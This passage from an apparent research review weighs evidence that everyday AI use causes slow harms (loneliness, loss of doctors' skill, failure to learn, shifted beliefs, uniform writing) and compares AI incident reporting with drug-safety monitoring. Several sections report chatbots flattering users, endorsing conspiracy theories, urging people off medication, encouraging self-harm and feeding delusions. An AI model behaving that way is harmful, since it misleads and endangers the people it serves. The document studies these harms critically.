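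Only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Most participants used ChatGPT for work and practical questions rather than for companionship. Some wrote that when they didn't have AI, they had asked family, friends or colleagues these questions. If that explains the result, a chatbot could make people slightly lonelier just because asking it is more convenient than asking someone they know.

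Participants knew which group they were in, and people who give up AI for two weeks may expect to become more sociable, which could affect their answers. The sample also left out anyone unwilling to stop for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most dependent users. Two weeks after the block ended, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey. People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from stopping, but the benefit did not vary with daily time on AI. A harm that accumulates over years could produce that pattern, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

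#### Following users for a year

Two studies published in 2026 followed users for about twelve months. In one of them, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. They surveyed participants four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increases in social chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation four months later, but they measured isolation with a single question. Chatbot use predicted no significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. Lonely people also turned to chatbots more, so loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

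Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after a year. After the researchers controlled for initial well-being and for use at the second survey, early use alone did not predict later well-being. People who were still heavy users at the second survey did report lower well-being and less time with others. But the researchers measured all three in that same survey, so they cannot tell whether the heavy use came first.

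The researchers also lost 63% of their sample, mostly because people had left the site where they were recruited. Heavy users and people with high well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can account for reasons for leaving that nobody recorded. They had no way of knowing how Character.AI had changed its models during the year.

Evidence from outside surveys also links AI companions to distress, but here too the companions may not be the cause. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion app, contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by other groups. In interviews with 18 companion users, though, people often said they had started during a period of loneliness, grief or separation.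 This is *confounding by indication*, where the reason for using a product is linked to the outcome. The same problem makes it harder to interpret a result in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who turn to AI for emotional support.

#### Comfort, and whom it helps

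Chatbots can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments lasting up to a week in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Researchers attributed the effect to feeling heard. But the Association for Psychological Science reports another experiment in which students who exchanged messages with a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely than students who used a supportive chatbot, and the chatbot did no better than a journal.

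The effects of AI use seem to depend on its purpose and design. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app called Flourish, found that the app helped students maintain positive moods. The Association for Psychological Science describes a separate experiment in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to later have it with the person concerned.

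Everyday chatbot use now seems fairly likely to have a small effect on loneliness, based mainly on the trial by Zhao and colleagues. It seems unlikely to have a large effect on the average adult's well-being within a month. We can infer little from either conclusion about children or a small minority who might be badly affected. The main trials enrolled adults, but Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite a survey in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, gathered 1,331 publicly reported incidents concerning children, but we cannot calculate a rate from these reports. Williams and Scurrell also regard it as an open question whether companion robots for older people add to human contact or replace it.

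### Loss of skill among doctors

The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look partly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals already record how often each doctor finds adenomas, so researchers can measure skill without relying on doctors to assess themselves.

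Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI software that detects polyps during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors had used the software for about three months. If the fall was real and AI caused it, patients whose doctors worked without AI were at greater risk of a missed adenoma.

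The fall in detection comes from an unrandomised comparison of the months before the software arrived with the months after, though *Brainrot* (2026) describes the study as one that assigned colonoscopies at random to AI or no AI. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

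*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives a definition that makes the difficulty precise. For a person who has had AI help up to time t, the *skilling effect* is

λₜ = (unaided performance at time t after repeated AI help) − (unaided performance at time t had the person never had AI help)

λₜ is negative if the person lost skill and positive if they learned from the AI. Researchers have to estimate the second term because it describes a performance that never took place. Budzyń and colleagues in effect used each group's earlier performance, which is a fair substitute only if nothing else that affects detection has changed since then.

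A newer and longer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, using this as a stand-in for adenomas.

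| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Given their starting rate of 28.3%, that interval includes anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside the interval, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a loss of that size but not against a somewhat smaller one.

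The two studies may not conflict. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. They also did only 100 to 312 examinations each with the software, after more than 1,000 in their careers. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations each in the final phase, too few to say much about any one of them. Both the Polish and Norwegian studies compared doctors with their own earlier results and had no parallel group that never used AI.

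Other reviews also treat the question as open. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies inconsistent. An editorial on work by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reads their results as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls lost skill in medicine a contested first signal and points to an earlier trial in which the same class of software did not improve detection. Doctors seem less likely to have come to depend on software that made so little difference.

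Any loss of skill has to be weighed against what patients gain while the AI is working. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The Swedish trial's three analyses cover cancers found, workload and cancers that surfaced between screenings. They do not show how well the radiologists would read scans if they stopped using the AI.

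### Learning and mental effort

AI use can also keep a person from learning a skill in the first place. This seems more likely than losing an old skill, since a beginner who has AI do the exercises never practises. In a trial with about a thousand Turkish high school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but scored 17% lower on a later unaided exam than classmates who had practised without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers showed no such loss, which suggests that the harm depends on how the tool is designed.

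*Brainrot* describes a smaller experiment with adults, in which Shen and Tamkin had 52 novice software engineers work with or without AI. Those with AI understood the material less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively, and they were not significantly faster. The paper also reports that almost 1,000 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group did better across data science tasks when they had AI, but doing better with AI does not show that they had learned to do the tasks themselves.

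*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied people solving logic puzzles with a simulated assistant. When asking for help cost less, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Weak solvers probably ask for more help, so part of this gap may have existed already. Skill was more closely linked to how much independent reasoning people still did than to how often they asked, which again suggests that how people use AI matters more than how much they use it.

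The best-known study of mental effort is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people, using electrical measurements, as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Connectivity, or how closely activity in different brain regions moves together, was weakest in the ChatGPT group. Each person wrote three essays, and 18 came back for a fourth, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without help and people who had worked without tools used ChatGPT.

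Lower brain activity is to be expected while software writes a person's essay. It matters more whether any deficit remains afterwards, and the study's only evidence on that comes from its fourth session, which had 18 people split between two conditions. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues also questioned the sample size and the analysis of the brain recordings, and pointed out inconsistencies in the reporting. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) includes the study among several short experiments that it compares to studying diet by measuring a single meal.

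Some studies run longer but measure less. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves about how they solved problems. The share who regarded AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. In the last wave, 63.6% felt confident of solving complex problems alone. The paper treats its results as signs that skills are eroding, but stated confidence is a poor measure of ability. People who have seen a chatbot solve hard problems may rate themselves lower even if their skills haven't changed.

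Older technologies have longer records of their effects on people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research finding that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If AI tools affect people in the same way, a test of routine performance could miss the loss, because it would appear only when something unusual happened.

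*The enrichment paradox* (2026) offers a mathematical model in which people who rely on a tool lose ability at a rate β. Its evidence includes the Polish colonoscopy result and a three-year study in which people who used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory. For each case, the paper sets β to reproduce the observed decline. A model with one adjustable number can match almost any single decline, so these fits do not test the theory. They also depend on the assumption that the tool caused each decline. The model is best read as an argument about how dependency could grow.

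### False beliefs and delusions

A chatbot that agrees with its user might, over months, strengthen a mistaken belief that friends would have challenged. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views, or less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. In their own three-week trial, however, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people who talked to a neutral one. Their intellectual humility was also unchanged, and they did not rate themselves more highly against the average person.

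When 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them and was easy to talk to. So even if three weeks of flattery has little effect on people's certainty, a company that optimises for what users prefer could expose many people to it for far longer.

Kirk and colleagues found that repeated use did shift one belief. After four weeks of using warm models, people agreed more with statements that AI is conscious or can feel, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation with a warm model produced no such difference a month later. Philosophers disagree about whether AI could be conscious, so this belief may not be false. But the finding shows that repeated use can change a general belief where a single use does not, as we would expect of a slow harm.

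We can learn little from these findings about clinical delusions, such as a fixed conviction that the chatbot has chosen the user for a mission. The evidence on such delusions comes mostly from individual cases. A trial of ordinary adults can easily miss a rare psychiatric harm. Suppose Kirk and colleagues had examined all 2,028 participants for new delusions and found none. By the rule of three, the true risk over those four weeks could still have been as high as 3/2,028, or about 1 in 680. Among ten million users, that would be nearly 15,000 people. People already prone to psychosis may face a higher risk than average, and a general sample contains few of them.

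### Harms with no identifiable victim

Some suspected harms would not make any one user worse off. Suppose AI improves every student's essay but makes the essays more alike. No student has reason to complain, yet readers get a narrower range of ideas.

There is some experimental evidence that using AI makes people's writing more similar. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from AI. Evaluators rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative and better written, particularly those by less creative writers. But those stories also resembled one another more. The experiment covered one short task, so it doesn't show whether published writing is converging, or whether writers who use AI for years learn to avoid its typical patterns.

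Parikh and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with a biased model shifted the writers' own attitudes, and others in which biased search suggestions moved voting preferences. If hundreds of millions of people use a handful of models with similar leanings, these shifts could all go in one direction and make opinion more uniform. There are no data for this larger effect, which depends on the shifts lasting, on the models sharing a bias, and on other influences not cancelling it. It would also be difficult to find a comparison group, because people who never use a chatbot still read what others write with one.

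Zhang and colleagues argue that when someone spends an evening with an AI companion, a friend or partner loses company too, so the harm may reach people who do not use AI. Zhao and colleagues' trial supports the idea that AI displaces some contact, but they did not measure what happened to the participants' friends.

The gradual loss of human control over institutions is the largest of these concerns and the furthest from being measured. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that need shrinks, and institutions may slowly stop responding to what people want. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it.

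The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much of an institution's good behaviour comes from needing people, and how much from laws, elections and habits that might survive without that need. Parikh and colleagues give examples of delegation that has already happened, such as the use of AI in insurance claims and emergency triage. The argument requires such delegation, but a hospital that sorts patients with software may still be firmly under human control. To show a gradual loss of control, researchers would have to measure over many years whether people can still overrule, correct or remove the systems that make decisions about them.

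### How this compares with the evidence against phenacetin

The evidence for any harm from AI is not yet as strong as the evidence against phenacetin. It is strongest for loneliness, where a randomised trial found an effect, but the effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation. One study of doctors raised concern about loss of skill, and another found no loss.

| Harm | Longest follow-up in the studies above | Strongest design | What remains unmeasured |
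|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and dependence | About 12 months (Folk and Dunn; Zhang and colleagues) | Randomised removal of AI for two weeks (Zhao and colleagues) | Several years of use; the most dependent users; children |
| Loss of existing skill | About two years for some doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | Comparison of the same doctors before, during and after AI | Years of routine use; a parallel group without AI; cancers missed as a result |
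| Failure to learn | Weeks | Randomised trial in schools (Bastani and colleagues) | Careers begun with AI |
| Reduced mental effort | A few months (Kosmyna and colleagues) | Small laboratory experiment | Whether anything is missing after the task |
| False beliefs and delusions | Four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) | Randomised trial of beliefs, not of delusions | How often delusions occur; people prone to psychosis |
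| More uniform writing and opinion | A single session | Randomised experiment on short stories | Whether writing and opinion converge across society |
| Loss of control over institutions | None | Argument | Almost everything, including how to measure it |

The case against phenacetin was strong because quite different kinds of evidence agreed, including the unusual kidney lesion. Studies of AI have found no similarly distinctive sign of harm, and few of them have been repeated by independent teams using the same measures. They do include randomised comparisons in people, which the early case against phenacetin lacked.

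Those comparisons cover weeks of use, while phenacetin took years to cause harm. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so at the end of 2026 even its earliest users have had it for only about four years.

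## Reports of individual cases, and why they miss slow harms

Most studies of slow harm from AI have followed no more than a few thousand people, whereas a reporting scheme is open to everyone who uses a product. Such a scheme also costs little to run and works from the first day of sale, so drug regulators still depend on the *spontaneous report*, an unsolicited account of a suspected harm sent by a doctor, user or company. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* describes collecting and analysing these reports as one of the pillars of drug safety monitoring in the European Union. Several groups of researchers now want a similar scheme for AI.

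### From the doctor to the database

Suppose a patient's skin blisters and peels ten days after she starts a new drug. Her doctor suspects the drug and sends the national reporting centre or the manufacturer a form with the patient's age and sex, the drug's name, the dates and a description of what happened. The form becomes an *individual case safety report*, which EUPATI's patient guide *EudraVigilance* defines as a document about one person's suspected reaction to a medicine.

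A coder then translates the doctor's words into standard terms. "Lyell's syndrome" and "toxic epidermal necrolysis" are two names for the same disease, so the coder gives reports of either one the same term, and a computer can count them together. Most regulators take these terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Staff also look for duplicates, since the doctor and the manufacturer may both have reported the same patient. The report then enters a database such as EudraVigilance, which covers the European Union.

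The database is too large for anyone to find patterns by reading it through, so software regularly scans it for pairs of a drug and a reaction that appear together unusually often. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* recommends objective criteria, where possible, for choosing which pairs to investigate. Experts then read the reports behind each pair to check whether the timing makes sense, whether another illness or drug could explain the reaction, and whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug. They may dismiss the pair, wait for more reports or ask for a proper study.

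### The two-by-two table

Since reports alone cannot show how often a drug causes harm, the software compares reports about one drug with reports about others. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) describes one way to do this, developed with data from Britain's Yellow Card Scheme. The method sorts every report in the database into one of four cells. The numbers here are invented.

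| | Reports of severe skin peeling | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The new drug | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 495 | d = 98,505 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction with the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/1,000) / (495/99,000) = 0.02/0.005 = 4

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

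ROR = ad/bc = (20 × 98,505)/(980 × 495) ≈ 4.1

The two results are close because skin peeling accounts for few of the reports in either row, so b is nearly as large as a + b and d is nearly as large as c + d.

A ratio based on two or three reports could easily be a fluke, so investigators add further conditions. A common rule, used in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds to odds of roughly one in twenty. In this example it is about 41, so the pair passes easily. According to *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*, the European Medicines Agency uses the PRR, while the Dutch reporting centre Lareb uses the ROR and requires the lower end of its 95% confidence interval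 to exceed 1. The interval is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

which here runs from 2.6 to 6.4, so the drug meets the Dutch criterion too.

There is decent evidence that this kind of screening helps. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 532 reactions that had been added to the official product information of 191 medicines between 2003 and 2007, and checked whether the PRR could have prompted an investigation sooner. It could have for about 54% of the clinically important reactions, according to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*. But the test covered only reactions that regulators had eventually recognised, so it left out any harm that everyone had missed.

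The calculation is also easy to misuse. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that the expected count comes from all the other reports in the database, so a high ratio means that people report the pair unusually often, which may or may not be because of the drug. According to the podcast Drug Safety Matters, some journals now refuse papers based on these databases because so many researchers have published such ratios as findings in themselves.

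### When a drug makes a common illness more common

Now suppose a million people take a different drug for several years. Without it, 20,000 of them (2%) would have had a heart attack in that time. The drug raises the risk by 30%, so 26,000 have one, and the drug caused 6,000 of those heart attacks.

The chance that the drug caused any one of these patients' heart attacks is 6,000/26,000, or about 23%. A doctor who attributes the heart attack to age, smoking or bad luck will be right more than three times out of four, so doctors have no particular reason to file a report. If they report one in a thousand of these heart attacks, the database receives 26 reports. Suppose it also holds 974 reports of other problems with the drug, and that heart attacks make up 2% of the reports for all other drugs.

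| | Reports of heart attack | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | 26 | 974 |
| All other drugs | 1,980 | 97,020 |

The PRR is 0.026/0.02, or 1.3, and chi-squared is about 1.5. The ROR is also about 1.3, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.9. No test flags the drug, although it has more reports of heart attack than the first drug had of skin peeling.

If all the counts were ten times larger, the PRR would still be 1.3, below the threshold of 2. But the lower end of the ROR's interval would rise to about 1.16, so the Dutch criterion would flag the pair. Experts reviewing it would then find 260 ordinary heart attacks, with nothing to distinguish those the drug had caused. They would also know that a ratio of 1.3 could arise simply because doctors prescribe the drug to older people.

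The ratio can even fall while the danger stays the same. If newspapers warned that the drug causes rashes and doctors reported another thousand rashes, b would roughly double and the PRR for heart attacks would drop to about 0.65, making the drug appear to protect the heart.

### How many reactions go unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers look intensively for drug reactions in a group of patients and then check how many were reported to the official scheme. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, found 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

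Doctors report severe reactions somewhat more often, but not reliably. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share that went unreported was still 85%. At that rate, the 20 reports of skin peeling in the first example would represent about 133 patients, far fewer than the 6,000 whom the second drug harmed. Actual reporting rates for toxic epidermal necrolysis can be even lower. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which doctors reported only 4% of 674 episodes over six years, although the disease is often fatal and drugs cause most cases.

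*Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen's Neuropsychiatric Safety* lists some mundane reasons for under-reporting: lack of awareness, difficulty in reporting, a belief that the reaction is minor and fear of the consequences. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update a 2009 review, which also found that under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals know and think about reporting. Training and simpler forms might help with all of these problems, but they would hardly help doctors report slow harms they never suspect. The 94% figure leaves such cases out, since researchers could count only the reactions they recognised themselves.

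Under-reporting would matter less if it affected everything equally. Let r with a subscript be the fraction of events in each cell that someone reports. Then

reported ROR = true ROR × (rₐ × r_d)/(r_b × r_c)

If doctors report 6% of every kind of case, the four fractions cancel and the ratio is correct. Suppose instead that they are a tenth as likely to report kidney failure in someone who takes headache powders as in someone who takes a drug already known to harm the kidneys, and that reporting is otherwise equal. Then rₐ is a tenth of r_c, and a true ratio of 4 appears as 0.4.

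Something similar would probably have happened with phenacetin. If Swiss doctors had used yellow cards around 1950, many would have suspected sulfonamides and antibiotics, as Spühler and Zollinger did. The cards might have revealed the right cause only if they had listed everything each patient took, including powders bought without a prescription. Then the rare kidney lesion would have stood out strongly among the reports for phenacetin mixtures.

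Reports of slow harms also often lack the details needed to judge them. A doctor can judge a rash from the date of the first tablet, but judging kidney damage requires the dose and years of use. EudraVigilance reports sometimes omit one or both. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that reports were 30% complete in the Canadian and American databases, 40% in the British one and 51% in the Danish one, though the differences partly reflect which items each database contains.

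### How AI incidents get into a database

AI has no widely used equivalent of the yellow card. The best-known collections of cases are drawn mainly from the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two main collections work.

Volunteers send the *AI Incident Database* mostly news articles, along with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, most of whom had come across an article and passed it on. The database listed 1,460 incidents by 2026.

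The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which is more automated. It takes groups of related articles from a commercial news service, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards (events that could have led to harm) and irrelevant stories. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Because the software groups articles only within a four-day window, a lawsuit filed a year after an injury may appear as a second incident.

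Before a harm reaches either collection, it has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise AI as the cause. Someone must then record it and pass the record to a person who will publish it. Finally, the database has to pick up the story and judge it to be within scope. The chances at these six steps multiply. To use invented figures, if a harm has an 80% chance of passing each step, about 26% of cases get through. If it has only a 20% chance at each of the first two steps, because it is hard to see and hard to blame on AI, the figure falls to 1.6%. Modest obstacles can therefore remove nearly all cases of a slow harm.

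Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply in English to be reported easily. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country. It penalises residents of certain postcodes for years, until the lender replaces it without anyone having noticed the pattern.

Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows how much a count of incidents can miss. They searched the OECD monitor for United States incidents in 2025 and found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. They then combined rates published by OpenAI with estimates of chatbot use, and concluded that there were about 4 million American conversations that year in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The estimate is rough because it applies ChatGPT's rates to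 every other chatbot, and most of these conversations presumably did not end in injury. But even if it is a hundred times too high, almost none of the conversations were recorded as incidents. They conclude that surveys and data from the companies are needed to monitor harms this private.

### What 1,331 incidents involving children include

The incidents that Jiao and colleagues gathered come mostly from the same sources: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database, and the rest from a similar collection called AIAAIC. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation account for 447 of them, or a third. Another 409 involve psychological harm, including 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use, so some slow harms do appear. But the coders put none of the 1,331 incidents in their category for desensitisation, the gradual dulling of a child's reactions.

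Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking of dangers. They think dependency, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional problems are probably under-counted, because such harms rarely produce a single event to report. In one of their cases, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after talking for months with a character on Character.AI, and the coders recorded the harm as loss of life. If a child in a similar situation had become withdrawn and later recovered, there would probably have been no lawsuit, article or recorded incident.

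Classifying the harms was also difficult. Two trained coders, working independently with a written codebook, classified a sample of 150 incidents serious enough to make the news. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure behind it. Both are below 0.80, the usual standard for firm conclusions.

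### Borrowing statistics from epidemics

Epidemiologists know that recorded cases of a disease can rise because more people are ill, because more people get tested or because newspapers cover it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from disease surveillance to the AI Incident Database. It tries to correct the counts for late reporting, media attention and the amount of use, and then assigns each month to one of six phases. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to a final stage in which incidents are rare and under control.

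Self-driving cars in California gave them a rare chance to check the results, because companies that test the cars there must report every collision to the state within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly counts in the AI Incident Database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the official ones. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it to just 0.20. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore

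κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

where 1 would be perfect agreement.

This comparison is a little unfair to the database, because companies must report even a scraped bumper, which few newspapers would write about. The database may do better with fatal crashes. Still, collisions are sudden and happen in public, and a collection of news stories that tracks them this badly is unlikely to do better with a gradual loss of skill.

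A second case, on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), was more encouraging. The raw number of incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted series had already shifted in March 2022. If that is right, the correction would have given more than half a year's extra warning. However, Abraham and colleagues had no official count to check it against, and they estimated how available the tools were from the popularity of software projects on GitHub. They conclude that the statistics cannot determine the phase by themselves, and recommend panels of experts who know how people use the technology. A more basic problem for slow harms is that a correction can only adjust the reports already in a database, so it cannot make up for harms that nobody reported.

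### Proposals for reporting by users

A scheme could collect reports directly from users instead of waiting for journalists. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, call for schemes in which people report bad experiences with a single AI system. The organisers would decide in advance what sort of pattern should lead to action, then analyse the reports together as they came in. A company could run such a scheme for its own product, a hospital for software it has bought, or a charity for a bank's lending algorithm.

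Dai and colleagues contrast two American reporting systems to show why analyzing reports together matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from the complaints as a whole. The vaccine reporting system is used to find patterns across reports. After doctors noticed inflammation of the heart muscle in people who had received COVID-19 vaccines, analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men.

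The main AI example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Complaints spread quickly on social media because the fault appeared suddenly, affected nearly everyone and was easy to show in a funny or alarming screenshot.

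Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing partners and relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" while talking to ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been developing for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. Dai and colleagues found no comparable response from OpenAI. They suggest that the problem was harder to fix than a bad update, and that a series of personal stories puts less pressure on a company than evidence of a pattern does.

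Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, compared 11 reporting systems covering medicines, aviation, computer security and other fields. They recommend that a scheme for AI begin with a short, clear list of severe events and require reports only of these, while letting people report milder harms voluntarily. They worry that broad criteria would overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. They also favour legal protection or anonymity for those who report, as in the American scheme for pilots.

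That is sensible for an agency with few staff, but it would make reporting most slow harms voluntary, at least until one ended in a death. Recognizing a slow harm is the hardest part of reporting it, and Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports are useful only if people can tell that a reportable event has happened.

### Reporting without a clinician

Before reporting a suspected drug harm, a clinician examines the patient, considers what is usual for someone of that age, asks about medicines and names the problem. Kincaid-Smith recognised the kidneys in Melbourne as abnormal because she had seen so many others in London. A chatbot user has to do all of this alone, usually with only one case to go on.

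Some slow changes are too small for a person to notice. Nobody could feel a change in loneliness as small as the one Zhao and colleagues measured and trace it to a chatbot. Other changes, such as a radiologist's loss of skill, stay hidden while the software works. People who do report a harm may have noticed something real, or a recent article about AI and loneliness may have prompted them.

Coding the reports would also be difficult. Suppose eight people report that they can no longer write well without AI. Two mention emails, two say their memory has gone, two describe a loss of confidence and two say they feel stupid. Without an agreed dictionary, a coder could reasonably file these under four headings with two reports each, all below the usual minimum of three. Language models could help by grouping descriptions that mean roughly the same thing, but someone would still have to decide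 what counts as the same harm and keep to that decision for years so that early and late reports remained comparable.

The statistics would also work less well. A PRR compares one product with all the others in the database, and a drug database contains thousands of unrelated medicines. If every chatbot makes its users slightly lonelier, loneliness will make up about the same share of each chatbot's reports, and every ratio will be close to 1. Including different kinds of AI products, such as translation software, would provide some contrast. But people who use translation software probably wouldn't think to report loneliness, so a high ratio for chatbots might only reflect this difference in reporting.

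AI reports could be more complete than drug reports. A user could attach the conversation, and the company could add the model version and the date the account was opened. Few doctors can supply such a full record of what a patient took. The extra detail would make it much easier to investigate a harm somebody had already noticed.

Family and friends could partly replace the clinician. Dai and colleagues would let people close to a user send reports. In their example, a chatbot has been telling someone's partner for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". A family member or friend can see a change that the user cannot, if the change is large and strange enough.

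### Which harms such reports suit

How fast a harm develops therefore matters less than whether someone can recognise it and connect it with the product. Phenacetin took years to destroy a kidney, but the damage was unusual enough that doctors could still learn from individual cases.

| Suspected harm from AI | Who might notice | Would reports reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model suddenly becomes flattering or reckless | Many users, within days | Very likely |
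| Software that writes medical notes keeps making the same error | Clinicians who correct the notes | Likely |
| Delusions that grow over weeks of conversation | Family and friends | Probably, but not how often they occur |
| Compulsive use | Parents, partners, sometimes the user | Severe cases only |
| A small increase in loneliness | Almost nobody | Very unlikely |
| Gradual loss of a professional skill | Nobody, while the AI is available | Very unlikely |
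| Writing or opinion that becomes more uniform | No individual user | No |

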